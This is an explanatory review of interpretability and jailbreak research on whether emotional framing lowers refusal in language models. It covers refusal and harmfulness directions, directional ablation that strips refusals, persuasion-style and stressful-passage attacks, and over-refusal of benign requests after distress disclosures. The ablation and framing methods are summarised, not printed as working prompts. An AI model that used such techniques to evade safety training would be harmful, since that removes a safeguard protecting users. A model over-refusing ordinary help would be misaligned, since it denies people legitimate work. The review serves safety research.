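# Does emotional framing suppress the refusal signal in language models?

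## How do researchers find refusal and harmfulness signals inside a model?

Developers train chat models to refuse, or decline to carry out, requests that would cause harm and to answer the rest. Trained models still comply with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Whether a model refuses depends on a request's wording as well as its content. Emotional framing is wording that adds an expressed feeling, a plea, a sympathetic reason or emotional pressure to a request without changing the task. It might lower an internal signal that causes refusal, make the model represent the request as less harmful, or change the answer without doing either.

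To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to measure refusal and harmfulness separately, without relying on the text the model writes. They get both measurements from the numbers inside the model. Nearly all of this work uses open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, because anyone can download them and examine those numbers.

### Tokens, layers and the chat template

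A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer makes two additions to each vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. Nothing overwrites the vector; the additions pile up. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. With $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, and leaving out some rescaling steps:

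$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention covers only the current token and those before it, so an activation cannot depend on later tokens. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it and starts again.

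Before a chat model receives a user's request, software wraps it in a chat template, which puts a marker before the request to open the user's turn, and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the paper on which most later work builds, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call everything after the request the post-instruction tokens. These tokens are a good place to look for signals because attention can carry information from the whole request to them. They are also the same for every request, so any difference in the model's activations at these positions has to come from the requests. The model produces the first word of its answer from the last of these positions.

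There is more direct evidence that refusal takes shape in the post-instruction tokens. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, left these tokens out of the prompt, models refused harmful requests much less often. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured how far each layer's additions tilt the next-word prediction towards refusing words, and how much larger this tilt is for harmful requests than for harmless ones. They ran part of this on six Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The MLP contribution was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.8 (in log-odds, summed over layers) at the token just before the answer. With reasoning switched off, the figure at the same place was 13.9. So in a model that reasons first, researchers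 should measure refusal at the end of the reasoning, not the end of the prompt. Older studies did not need to consider this because they used non-reasoning models.

Researchers can also use the same position to measure behaviour without generating a full answer. Refusals open in a few stock ways ("I'm sorry", "I cannot", "As an AI"), so Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens that usually start a refusal and take the log-odds of the total $P$, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. Weng and colleagues compare refusing words with a list of complying words instead of with the rest of the vocabulary. Both methods give a first-token refusal score.

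### A direction, in formulas and in a small example

Suppose a researcher records activations at one layer and one token position for a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones. The difference in means is the average of the first set minus the average of the second:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x(p), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

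Here $\hat{r}$ is the same vector scaled to length one. Researchers call it the refusal direction if adding it increases refusal and removing it reduces refusal. Three operations use $\hat{r}$.

$$\text{projection: } s(p) = \hat{r}\cdot x(p) \qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r} \qquad \text{steering: } x' = x + \alpha\,\hat{r}$$

Projection measures how far an activation lies along the direction, without changing the activation. For the refusal direction, this value is the refusal signal. Ablation sets the value to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Steering moves the activation along the direction by a chosen amount $\alpha$.

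Now shrink the activation from thousands of numbers to two. Let two harmful requests sit at (4, 6) and (6, 6), and two harmless ones at (1, 2) and (3, 2). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so $r$ = (3, 4), with length 5, and $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). A new request arrives at (6, 4). Its refusal signal is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.8. The harmful mean scores 7.8 and the harmless mean 2.8, so the newcomer lies much nearer the harmful group. Ablation subtracts 6.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.92, −1.44), whose signal is zero. Steering the harmless request at (1, 2) by the full length of $r$ takes it to (4, 6), exactly where one of the harmful requests was. (Real activations are less obliging.)

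Suppose we add a plea to the request at (6, 4). If the plea moves the activation to (5, 2), the refusal signal falls from 6.8 to 4.6. If the plea moves it about as far, but to (7.6, 2.8), the signal stays at 6.8. New wording always changes the activation in some way, but even a large change can leave the refusal signal the same.

Many papers report cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the length of the activation. In the second case, the cosine drops from 0.94 to 0.84 because the activation got longer, even though the projection stayed the same. The cosine matters because layers rescale an activation before they use it, but neither measure is simply the right one. If two studies of the same framing use different measures, that alone could make them disagree about whether the signal fell.

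### What happened when researchers removed and added the direction

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then intervened with each candidate on separate requests and picked one based on how refusal changed, not on how well it distinguished harmful from harmless requests.

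Two experiments then tested whether the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. The first used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers topics such as fraud, malware, harassment and disinformation. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these requests. Ablating the direction at every layer and token made the models refuse far less often, and they produced content that a separate safety classifier marked as unsafe. The second experiment used 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The unmodified models rarely refused these requests, but adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse.

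Test scores suggest that ablating the direction does not stop refusals simply by damaging the model. After ablation, Llama 3 70B's score fell only from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where scores fell in every model family, including by 2.3 points for Llama 3 70B. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions on misinformation and conspiracies are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

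The refusal direction's effect on behavior is clearer than what it represents. Under steering, Gemma 7B refused a request for three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Steering may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have started a refusal that the model then completed in the usual way, since refusals usually cite a danger. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and Arditi and colleagues list this as a limitation. They use "refusal direction" to describe a function, and the vector might actually encode harm, danger, or something without a simple name. This ambiguity is a serious problem for studying emotional framing. If a single measurement combines harm recognition with refusal, a drop after an emotional plea is equally consistent with suppressed refusal and changed harm recognition.

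### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao and colleagues studied this ambiguity in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. They read activations at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the template has closed the user's turn. Comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless requests that it accepts can't separate harmfulness from refusal, because every harmful request in that comparison is also a refused one. So they also collected the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused, all worded without tricks to get past the safety training. They then checked whether the activations for these mistakes fell in the cluster of refused harmful requests or the cluster of accepted harmless ones.

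At the last instruction token, the model's internal representations of harmful requests that it went on to accept clustered with those of other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse clustered with other harmless ones. At the last prompt token, both kinds of mistake clustered by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, and only at the last instruction token did both kinds cluster by harmfulness in all the models.

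Zhao and colleagues concede that the clusters alone do not show that the later position encodes refusal rather than harmfulness. That position might still encode harmfulness but get it wrong, which could be why the model erred. They therefore took the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token, called it the harmfulness direction, and steered the models with it. On Llama 2, this direction was roughly 84 degrees from the refusal direction (a cosine of about 0.1). But steering harmless requests along either direction made the models refuse, so refusal could not be used to test what each direction represents.

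Their way out was the reply-inversion task. After the request comes a question: could this prompt cause harm? The model must answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmful request the correct reply is now the agreeable-sounding word, and for a harmless one it is the word that sounds like a refusal. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcomes with two requests:

| Request in the question | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
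|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| A plainly harmful request | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The "Certainly" for the cake is convincing evidence that the vector changed something about how the model represents the request, because a vector that merely promoted refusing could not have produced the opposite of a refusal. There is weaker evidence for the companion claim, that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged. The "No" for the cake doesn't test this claim, because "No" is both the right answer and a refusing word. In the bottom row, adding the refusal direction turned "Certainly" into "No", more likely because the direction promotes refusing words whatever the question is than because pushing a model towards refusal makes a harmful request seem harmless. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness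 and refusal separately*, one of its authors added that the results are mixed when the model isn't forced to choose between the two words: the steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes still gives something like a "No".

Later studies support the separation between the harm and refusal directions. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) recovered both directions in five model families. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports stable harm directions in 12 models from four families, using as few as 100 labelled examples per class. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model.

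Layer depth and token choice both complicate using the two directions to measure harmfulness and refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found the directions tightly aligned around layer 12 and close to perpendicular only in the late layers, so a mid-layer reading may show harmfulness and refusal falling together when a late-layer reading would show them diverging. The last instruction token, unlike the template tokens, also differs from request to request, and a plea at the end of a request changes it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of that token explained the readings along the harm direction. Some signal remained once the comparison held the last token fixed. Harm readings then had a correlation of 0.74 between models from the same training recipe, about the same as for refusal readings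 (0.73 to 0.80).

### How single is the single direction?

Not very, as a description of the geometry. As a description of what steering does, it is better than one might expect.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did not average activations. They searched by optimisation for any direction with the right effects: adding more of it should raise refusal steadily, and ablating it should stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving answers to harmless ones unchanged. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone here is the set of all mixtures of a few basis arrows $b_1, \dots, b_n$ with no negative weights,

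$$\Big\{ \textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\},$$

and with two basis arrows it is the wedge between them. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models that they tested, cones of up to five dimensions controlled refusal, judging by 256 random directions from each cone. The worst directions in a cone got weaker as its dimension grew, though larger models coped better.

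Ablating one of two perpendicular directions leaves the projection on the other unchanged at that layer, but the next layer computes a nonlinear function of what is left, so the second projection can change there. In the same paper, Wollschläger and colleagues saw this with two perpendicular refusal directions, where ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating one left the expression of the other unchanged at every layer, and they still found several refusal directions that met this standard. In Gemma 2 2B, refusal fell further with each independent direction they removed, and removing four or more reduced it further than ablating the difference in means. They optimised all the directions towards the same sample answers, which may have hidden more distinct mechanisms. Because perpendicular directions can still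 affect each other, the low cosine between harmfulness and refusal is weak evidence that the two work separately. Most of the evidence for that comes from the reply-inversion task.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, studied a wider range of refusals, since models also decline requests that are incomplete or beyond their abilities. From four datasets they built 11 categories, including crime, hate speech, professional advice, unsupported tasks, requests that treat the model as a person (such as questions about its childhood), and over-refusal. They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each category. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, or about 53 to 66 degrees, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

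Steering with each of the 11 directions had similar effects on how often the model refused. On a test set where unsteered Gemma refused half the harmful requests and half the harmless ones, adding any of the directions raised refusal to 92–100% for the harmful half and 93–100% for the harmless half. Steering this strong would hide differences between the directions, but Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and saw the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with refusal rising slightly more slowly for the non-safety directions. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which barely affected Qwen 7B. The style of refusal did vary by direction. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human, the one from incomplete requests produced short, confused replies, and several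 of the safety directions produced mentions of illegality or harm.

Ablation showed much clearer differences between the categories. Removing a single category's direction undid 0% to 14% of Gemma's refusals on a pool of harmful requests and 1% to 74% of Qwen's. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories undid 81% in Gemma, 87% in Qwen and 70% in Llama 3 8B. The low single-category figures seem inconsistent with the near-complete loss of refusal that Arditi and colleagues had reported for two of the same models. The newer study averaged over 32 requests per side, compared with 128 in the older one, and tested a wider range of refusals, but it is unclear whether these differences explain the gap.

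Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find what the directions share. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at once. The features often have a recognisable meaning, such as a request for illicit content, while the raw numbers in an activation rarely do. A small set of features was active across all kinds of refusal, and many others were specific to one style or subject. The directions seem to be different blends of these shared and specific features, which would explain why adding any of them has much the same effect.

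In a study of emotional framing, a drop in activation along one refusal direction is therefore informative. Finding no change doesn't rule out an effect, because the framing could have acted on a component that the chosen direction doesn't capture.

### Predicting refusal and causing it

Every direction described so far began as a correlation. Comparing average activations for two groups of requests shows that the activations contain information about harm or refusal, but not that the model uses it. The same is true of probes, the simple classifiers trained on activations that researchers often use instead. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) outlines how researchers learned this. A probe can score well by memorising words, so researchers introduced control tasks that measure how well it can learn random labels. Researchers later removed the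 direction a probe had found and checked whether the model's behaviour got worse.

Removing features that a probe relies on often has little effect on the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truthfulness probe for Gemma 2 9B into sparse-autoencoder features. Ablating features that had high weight in the probe and to which the model's true-or-false answer was also sensitive flipped 13% to 27% of answers. Ablating the same number of features that only had high weight in the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Activations can also influence an answer when a probe can barely read the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in the middle layers of an image model that counts objects. In the model's final layer, a probe could easily read the count, but changing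 the activations had almost no effect on the answer.

Weng and colleagues compared 18 models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Probes could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the raw models, and the training did not systematically improve this. But the MLP contribution that turns harmful requests into refusing words grew in all 18 pairs. A model can therefore have a readable harm signal that does little to trigger refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates alone cannot show whether a model has lost the harm signal or has kept it and stopped acting on it.

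Arditi and colleagues chose the refusal direction by intervention, so the evidence that it affects behaviour is stronger than for most directions, but its exact effect still matters. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied a related behaviour, declining to answer factual questions, in Qwen3 1.7B. Three directions, obtained in different ways and 50 to 81 degrees apart, each turned most wrong answers into refusal openings. Only about a third of those openings became refusals; the rest returned to an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations gave the same proportion. In that small model, then, steering produced the first few words of a refusal and had no further effect, so a study that scored only the first token would have overstated how often it caused refusals by about threefold.

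Similarly, a lower projection onto the refusal direction when a request includes an emotional plea only predicts that the model is less likely to refuse. If researchers add back the missing amount without removing the plea and the model refuses again, that is evidence that the lower projection caused it to comply.

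## Do emotional requests make models refuse less?

Emotional requests sometimes make models refuse less, but the increases in compliance are mostly small, and several recent experiments found more refusal. The results disagree partly because researchers use "emotional" for at least four different additions to a request.

### Four kinds of emotional framing

Take a harmless question, such as how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge.

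| Kind of framing | What the user might add to the rice question |
|---|---|
| A stated feeling | The user is frightened |
| A sympathetic reason | The rice is for a sick parent |
| Pressure on the model | A caring assistant would not let the user down |
| An emotional passage before an unrelated request | A first-person account of a car crash |

These additions give the model different information. A sympathetic reason is evidence of what the user intends, so a model that becomes more willing to help may be responding sensibly. A stated feeling is weaker evidence of intent, and fear or despair can also suggest that the user is at risk, which is a reason for caution. Pressure shows only which answer the user wants. Most of the EmotionPrompt phrases, which researchers add to the end of ordinary tasks to improve performance, are of this kind. A passage about a car crash is irrelevant to rice,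 so if it changes the answer, the model is unlikely to be using better judgement.

Studies also measure different outcomes. Most attack studies report harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. This share can stay low even when a model rarely refuses, because some answers that aren't refusals contain nothing harmful. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a paper on how models respond to suicidal thoughts, separates refusing to give harmful help from refusing to engage with a person who wants support. Some studies also count it as a refusal when a model responds to a distressed user's practical question with only sympathy.

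### Stressful passages before an unrelated request

Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the fourth kind in *FreakOut-LLM*. They put a passage of about 200 tokens in the system prompt, which normally holds a developer's instructions, and then sent a harmful request as the user's message. Five passages were stressful first-person scenes, including a combat ambush, a hurricane and a home invasion. Six were relaxing, and two were neutral, one of them about legislatures with two chambers. Ten models each received all 520 requests in AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, with every passage. A classifier judged each answer without seeing the passage.

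Harmful compliance was 2.61% after stressful passages and 1.58% after neutral ones, a difference of about one harmful answer per hundred requests. The odds ratio was 1.67 (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 1.99), which at rates this low is close to the ratio of the two percentages. The rate was 1.61% after relaxing passages, about the same as after neutral ones, and 1.81% with no system prompt.

Five of the ten models changed significantly: Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Command R7B, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3 8B had the largest relative change, from 1.25% to 3.77%. The other five may also have been affected. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced so few harmful answers that its odds ratio of 2.21 had an interval from 0.49 to 9.96, which is compatible with anything from a halving to a tenfold increase in the odds.

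The main comparison uses 36,400 answers, but they are far from independent because they come from only seven passages and the same 520 requests. Comparing whole passages is safer, and Kuznetsov and colleagues report rates by passage for the five open-weight models. In the short versions, harmful compliance was 3.23% to 4.19% for the five stressful passages and 1.96% to 2.73% for the eight others. If the labels made no difference, the stressful passages would have the five highest rates by chance once in 1,287 times, so something about those passages does raise compliance.

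It is harder to say whether that something is stress, because every stressful passage describes physical danger and none of the calm ones does. Testing a calm account of a dangerous event, or a distressing scene with no physical threat, would help separate the effect of the emotion from that of the subject. It is also unclear whose emotion this is, since the model may treat a first-person scene in the system prompt more as a character to play than as the words of a frightened user.

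Kuznetsov and colleagues tried to answer this with psychology questionnaires. After each passage, they measured how much probability the five open-weight models gave to different answers on scales for anxiety, depression, stress and similar states. They say the scores don't imply that models feel anything. Across 22 passages, counting long and short versions separately, all five scales correlated with harmful compliance at 0.70 or more in absolute value. They conclude that the induced state predicts whether an attack succeeds.

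That conclusion goes too far. Stressful passages score high on distress and also produce more harmful answers, so the correlation would be strong even if the scores only separated stressful passages from the others. A better test is whether the scores predict compliance among the stressful passages alone. For those ten, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.1 for both depression and stress overload, and it is also negative for the two anxiety scales. The long military passage has the highest depression score of all and the lowest harmful compliance of any stressful passage. Ten passages are too few to rule out a relationship, but there is no sign in these data that more distress means more compliance.

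### Rewriting the request in an emotional style

Putting the emotion into the request itself is an older idea. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) rewrote requests using 40 persuasion techniques and, according to Kuznetsov and colleagues, reached harmful compliance rates of up to 92%.

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, tested style more systematically. They took 512 harmful requests from three public collections and rewrote each in 11 styles, once with fixed templates and once with GPT-4.1. They tested sixteen models, from a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o mini and Grok 4, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. The table gives average rates for the 200 requests from HarmBench, one of the collections. The last column covers only harmful answers to requests that had not produced one in their plain form.

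| Style | Harmful compliance (%) | Of which new (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| Fearful | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Compassionate | 12.2 | 8.7 |
| *Plain wording* | *10.4* | – |
| Sad | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Polite | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Flattering | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Pleading | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Angry | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Threatening | 2.8 | 1.1 |

Panda and Rai don't list the result for plain wording beside those for the styles. The 10.4% is the average of their plain-wording results for the 16 models. If they averaged the styles the same way, only three styles produced more harmful compliance than plain wording, and one of those, curiosity, is barely an emotion. Pleading, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear of emotional manipulation, cut harmful compliance by more than half.

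This is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline claim that style raises harmful compliance by up to 57 percentage points. The discrepancy seems to come from how successes are counted. With GPT-4.1's rewrites, average harmful compliance on HarmBench is 36.1%, but no single style exceeds 13.8%. An average over styles can't be higher than every style in it, so the larger figure must count a request as a success if any of its 11 versions worked. That is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but a poor measure of emotion's effect because it compares eleven attempts with one.

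The fearful style got harmful answers to 13.2% of requests. The last column of the table shows that 9.7 points of that were new, while the plain request had also worked for the other 3.5. But plain requests had worked 10.4% of the time, so the fearful wording also prevented harmful answers to about 7% of requests. The net effect of fear was an increase of about 3 points.

### Did the rewrites keep the meaning?

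Emotional framing, as used here, leaves the task unchanged. Panda and Rai instructed GPT-4.1 to preserve the meaning of each request, but they don't report checking whether it did.

They do offer an indirect test, in which GPT-4.1 rewrote each styled request again, in neutral language, before the target model saw it. On HarmBench, average harmful compliance fell from 36.1% to 11.0%, almost exactly the rate for plain requests. Panda and Rai take drops like this as causal evidence that style, rather than incidental paraphrasing, was responsible. That would be reasonable if HarmBench were the only evidence. But on a second collection, JailbreakHub, average compliance was 32.1% for plain requests, 48.7% for styled ones and 5.7% after neutralising. If the second rewrite had only removed the style, the rate should have returned to about 32%, but it fell to less than a fifth of that. The rewrite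 must therefore have also removed or softened something else that had been getting harmful answers.

Some styles may work better because they make the request less direct and personal. Panda and Rai print only one request in all 11 styles. In the three most successful styles (fearful, curious and compassionate), it becomes a more impersonal question and no longer asks directly on the user's own behalf. In the pleading style, one of the weaker ones, it stays close to the original. One example proves little, however.

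Changing a request's grammar can make models refuse less, even without adding emotion. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rephrased the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, all originally commands, in seven other grammatical forms and gave 16 models ten tries at each. Compared with the commands, the most effective form raised the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer by between 15 percentage points (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 (Apertus 8B). These figures can't be compared directly with the style rates above, because they use only the most effective form and count a request if any of the ten tries produced a harmful answer. But the increases are large enough that when an emotional rewrite also turns a command into a question, the question could account for the whole effect.

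Changing what the user asks the model to produce has an even larger effect. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), models complied every time with 263 of 265 requests rewritten to ask for a different output, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference. If an emotional rewrite also makes the requested answer even slightly more general or less usable, the increase in compliance could therefore be mistaken for an effect of emotion.

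### The same words in a different voice

Speech avoids this problem because a speaker can change the emotion without changing the words. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a speech synthesiser to read the 520 AdvBench requests in a neutral voice and in angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad voices, each at three intensities. They kept a recording only when at least three annotators agreed on its emotion and intensity. They then gave the recordings to ten models that accept audio and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were harmful.

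Emotion changed the rate of harmful answers, but no single emotion was the most dangerous across models. In eight of the ten models, the neutral voice gave a lower rate than the average of all six voices. In the other two, SALMONN 7B and SpeechGPT, it gave the highest rate. The differences were often small in absolute terms. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful answers to 3.1% of requests in a neutral voice and 4.8% in a disgusted one, its worst. For the SALMONN models, which were far less safe to begin with, the best and worst voices were 10 to 13 percentage points apart.

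Feng and colleagues then looked at intensity, using the emotion that had the worst result for each model. They write that most models were least safe at medium intensity, but their figures show this for five of the ten. Two were least safe at low intensity, two at high, and one didn't change. The clearest case was MiniCPM-o 2.6, which gave harmful answers to about 3.5% of requests in an angry voice at low and medium intensity and 16.9% at high. With 520 requests per condition, a difference of one percentage point is about five answers, so several of the medium-intensity peaks could be noise.

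The spoken requests keep the words and the speaker the same, so they are better evidence than the rewrites are that emotion alone can affect safety. SALMONN 7B gave harmful answers to 21.7% of requests in a fearful voice, compared with 34.2% in a neutral voice, so the results don't support a general rule that distress makes models comply.

### Reasons, disclosures and pressure in newer models

Most of the 2026 studies of more capable models isolate the effect of a single addition to the request, so their results are easier to interpret. In several, the addition made models refuse more often.

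*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) uses 176 harmful tasks for AI agents, each with a benign counterpart. It compares three versions of each task: the task alone, the task after a short biography about work and hobbies, and the task after the same biography with one more sentence disclosing a mental health condition. The last two versions differ only in that sentence, which states a fact rather than a feeling but is close to the first kind of framing. The table gives refusal rates in percent for four of the eight models.

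| Model | Harmful: task alone | Harmful: biography | Harmful: with disclosure | Benign: task alone | Benign: biography | Benign: with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9 | 52.8 | 59.1 | 11.4 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2 | 38.1 | 43.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7 | 56.8 | 61.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

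On harmful tasks, adding the disclosure to the biography raised refusal in six of the eight models and lowered it slightly in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro. After correction for testing many models, none of these changes was statistically significant, and the same was true on benign tasks. The biography alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's refusal of benign tasks by a statistically significant ten points, although it contained only unemotional details such as reading and watching films. Researchers who compared an emotional preamble with no preamble would attribute that effect to emotion.

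Yildirim also added a standard jailbreak prompt, which tells the model not to refuse. With this prompt, the disclosure lowered refusal by eight or nine points in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini and raised it by eight in Gemini 3 Flash. These changes weren't statistically significant either. Adding the jailbreak prompt is evidently enough to disrupt the tendency towards caution.

Stated reasons can also raise refusal. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports that average refusal across eight models rose from 55% to 63% when requests for help with research misconduct included a motive. The motives were not necessarily sympathetic, so this is evidence about reasons in general. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of coercive control in relationships, found that presenting surveillance of a partner as protective care rather than as love raised refusal in every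 language tested. Citing a history of betrayal, which casts the controlling partner as the injured one, did not raise it. Replies also became more protective as the partner's distress increased.

Stated reasons can also reduce refusal without any emotional content. *DeflectBench* (2026), which asks models to write fallacious arguments, found that one stated purpose brought refusal close to zero in all four models tested, while two others triggered refusal in two of the four. Refusal barely depended on which claim the argument was about. A study therefore has to compare a sympathetic reason with an equally informative unemotional one to show that sympathy matters.

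Evidence on pressure is more divided. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, by having a scripted user push a wrong answer or a contested opinion three times. The models ended up endorsing it in 15.0% of conversations when the user simply repeated it, and in 13.2% when the user also expressed joy, despair or a change of mood. In comparisons of the same model on the same question, emotion lowered endorsement by 3.2 points. Most of these conversations tested whether a model stands by an answer, not whether it refuses a harmful request. When users asked Claude Sonnet 5 to endorse a personal choice and their mood changed from joy to despair, endorsement fell from 85% to 30% in one turn. At the same turn, it was 72% among users who had been in despair throughout. The change from joy to despair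 seems to have prompted caution that constant despair did not.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested harmful requests with and without a fixed ending that urged the model to comply. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on flattering and over-agreeable answers, which substantially weakened refusal under pressure. They then repeated the training with a method that limits how much sycophancy a model learns. In the largest model, the method cut sycophancy by 62% relative to ordinary fine-tuning but raised refusal of direct requests by only 2.1%. Under pressure, selected versions of the same model refused 41.1% more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. So a model's readiness to please can affect refusal much more when the user applies pressure. Wang and colleagues note that they did not measure whether the models still recognised the requests as harmful, so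 it remains unclear whether pressure overrides a correct judgement or changes it.

### Opposite effects in the same model

Compliance increases most when researchers rewrite the request to add emotion, which also changes its grammar and possibly its meaning. When they leave the request unchanged and add a plain statement of distress, models often refuse more. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a first-person statement of distress raised Qwen3 8B's refusal of benign requests from 5.7% to 22.9% and left its harmful compliance near zero. This is the same model whose harmful compliance tripled after stressful passages.

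A frightening scene in the system prompt made Qwen3 8B slightly more likely to give harmful answers, but a distressed user made it four times as likely to leave a harmless question unanswered. If emotional language simply lowered the refusal signal, the model should have answered more of both the harmful and the harmless requests.

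## How could an experiment tell the possible mechanisms apart?

Two kinds of emotional wording moved Qwen3 8B's answers in opposite directions, but we can't tell why from the answers alone. Researchers can first work out what each possible mechanism would do inside the model, then measure the harmfulness and refusal signals with and without the emotional wording. Finally, they can change those signals to see whether the answer changes.

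### Three causal chains

The simplest account of an ordinary refusal is a chain of causes:

$$\text{request} \to \text{harmfulness signal} \to \text{refusal signal} \to \text{first words} \to \text{full answer}$$

Like the refusal signal, the harmfulness signal is a projection, in this case onto the harmfulness direction.

Emotional framing could interfere with this chain in three places. It could lower the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful (refusal suppression). It could make the model represent the request as less harmful, which would then lower the refusal signal (changed harm recognition). Or it could leave both the harm representation and the refusal signal unchanged and affect the answer in some other way, perhaps by making a sympathetic opening more likely than "I'm sorry" (downstream change).

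The table gives the predictions for a case where framing turns a refusal into compliance. Restoring a signal means steering it back to its value for the plain request.

| | Refusal suppression | Changed harm recognition | Downstream change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness signal | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |
| Refusal signal | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| First-token refusal score | Falls | Falls | Falls or unchanged |
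| Full answer | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Restoring the harmfulness signal | Nothing to restore | Refusal returns | Nothing to restore |
| Restoring the refusal signal | Refusal returns | Refusal returns | Nothing to restore |

When framing makes a model refuse a harmless request, the same predictions apply in the opposite direction. The signals rise, so restoring them means lowering them to their level without the framing.

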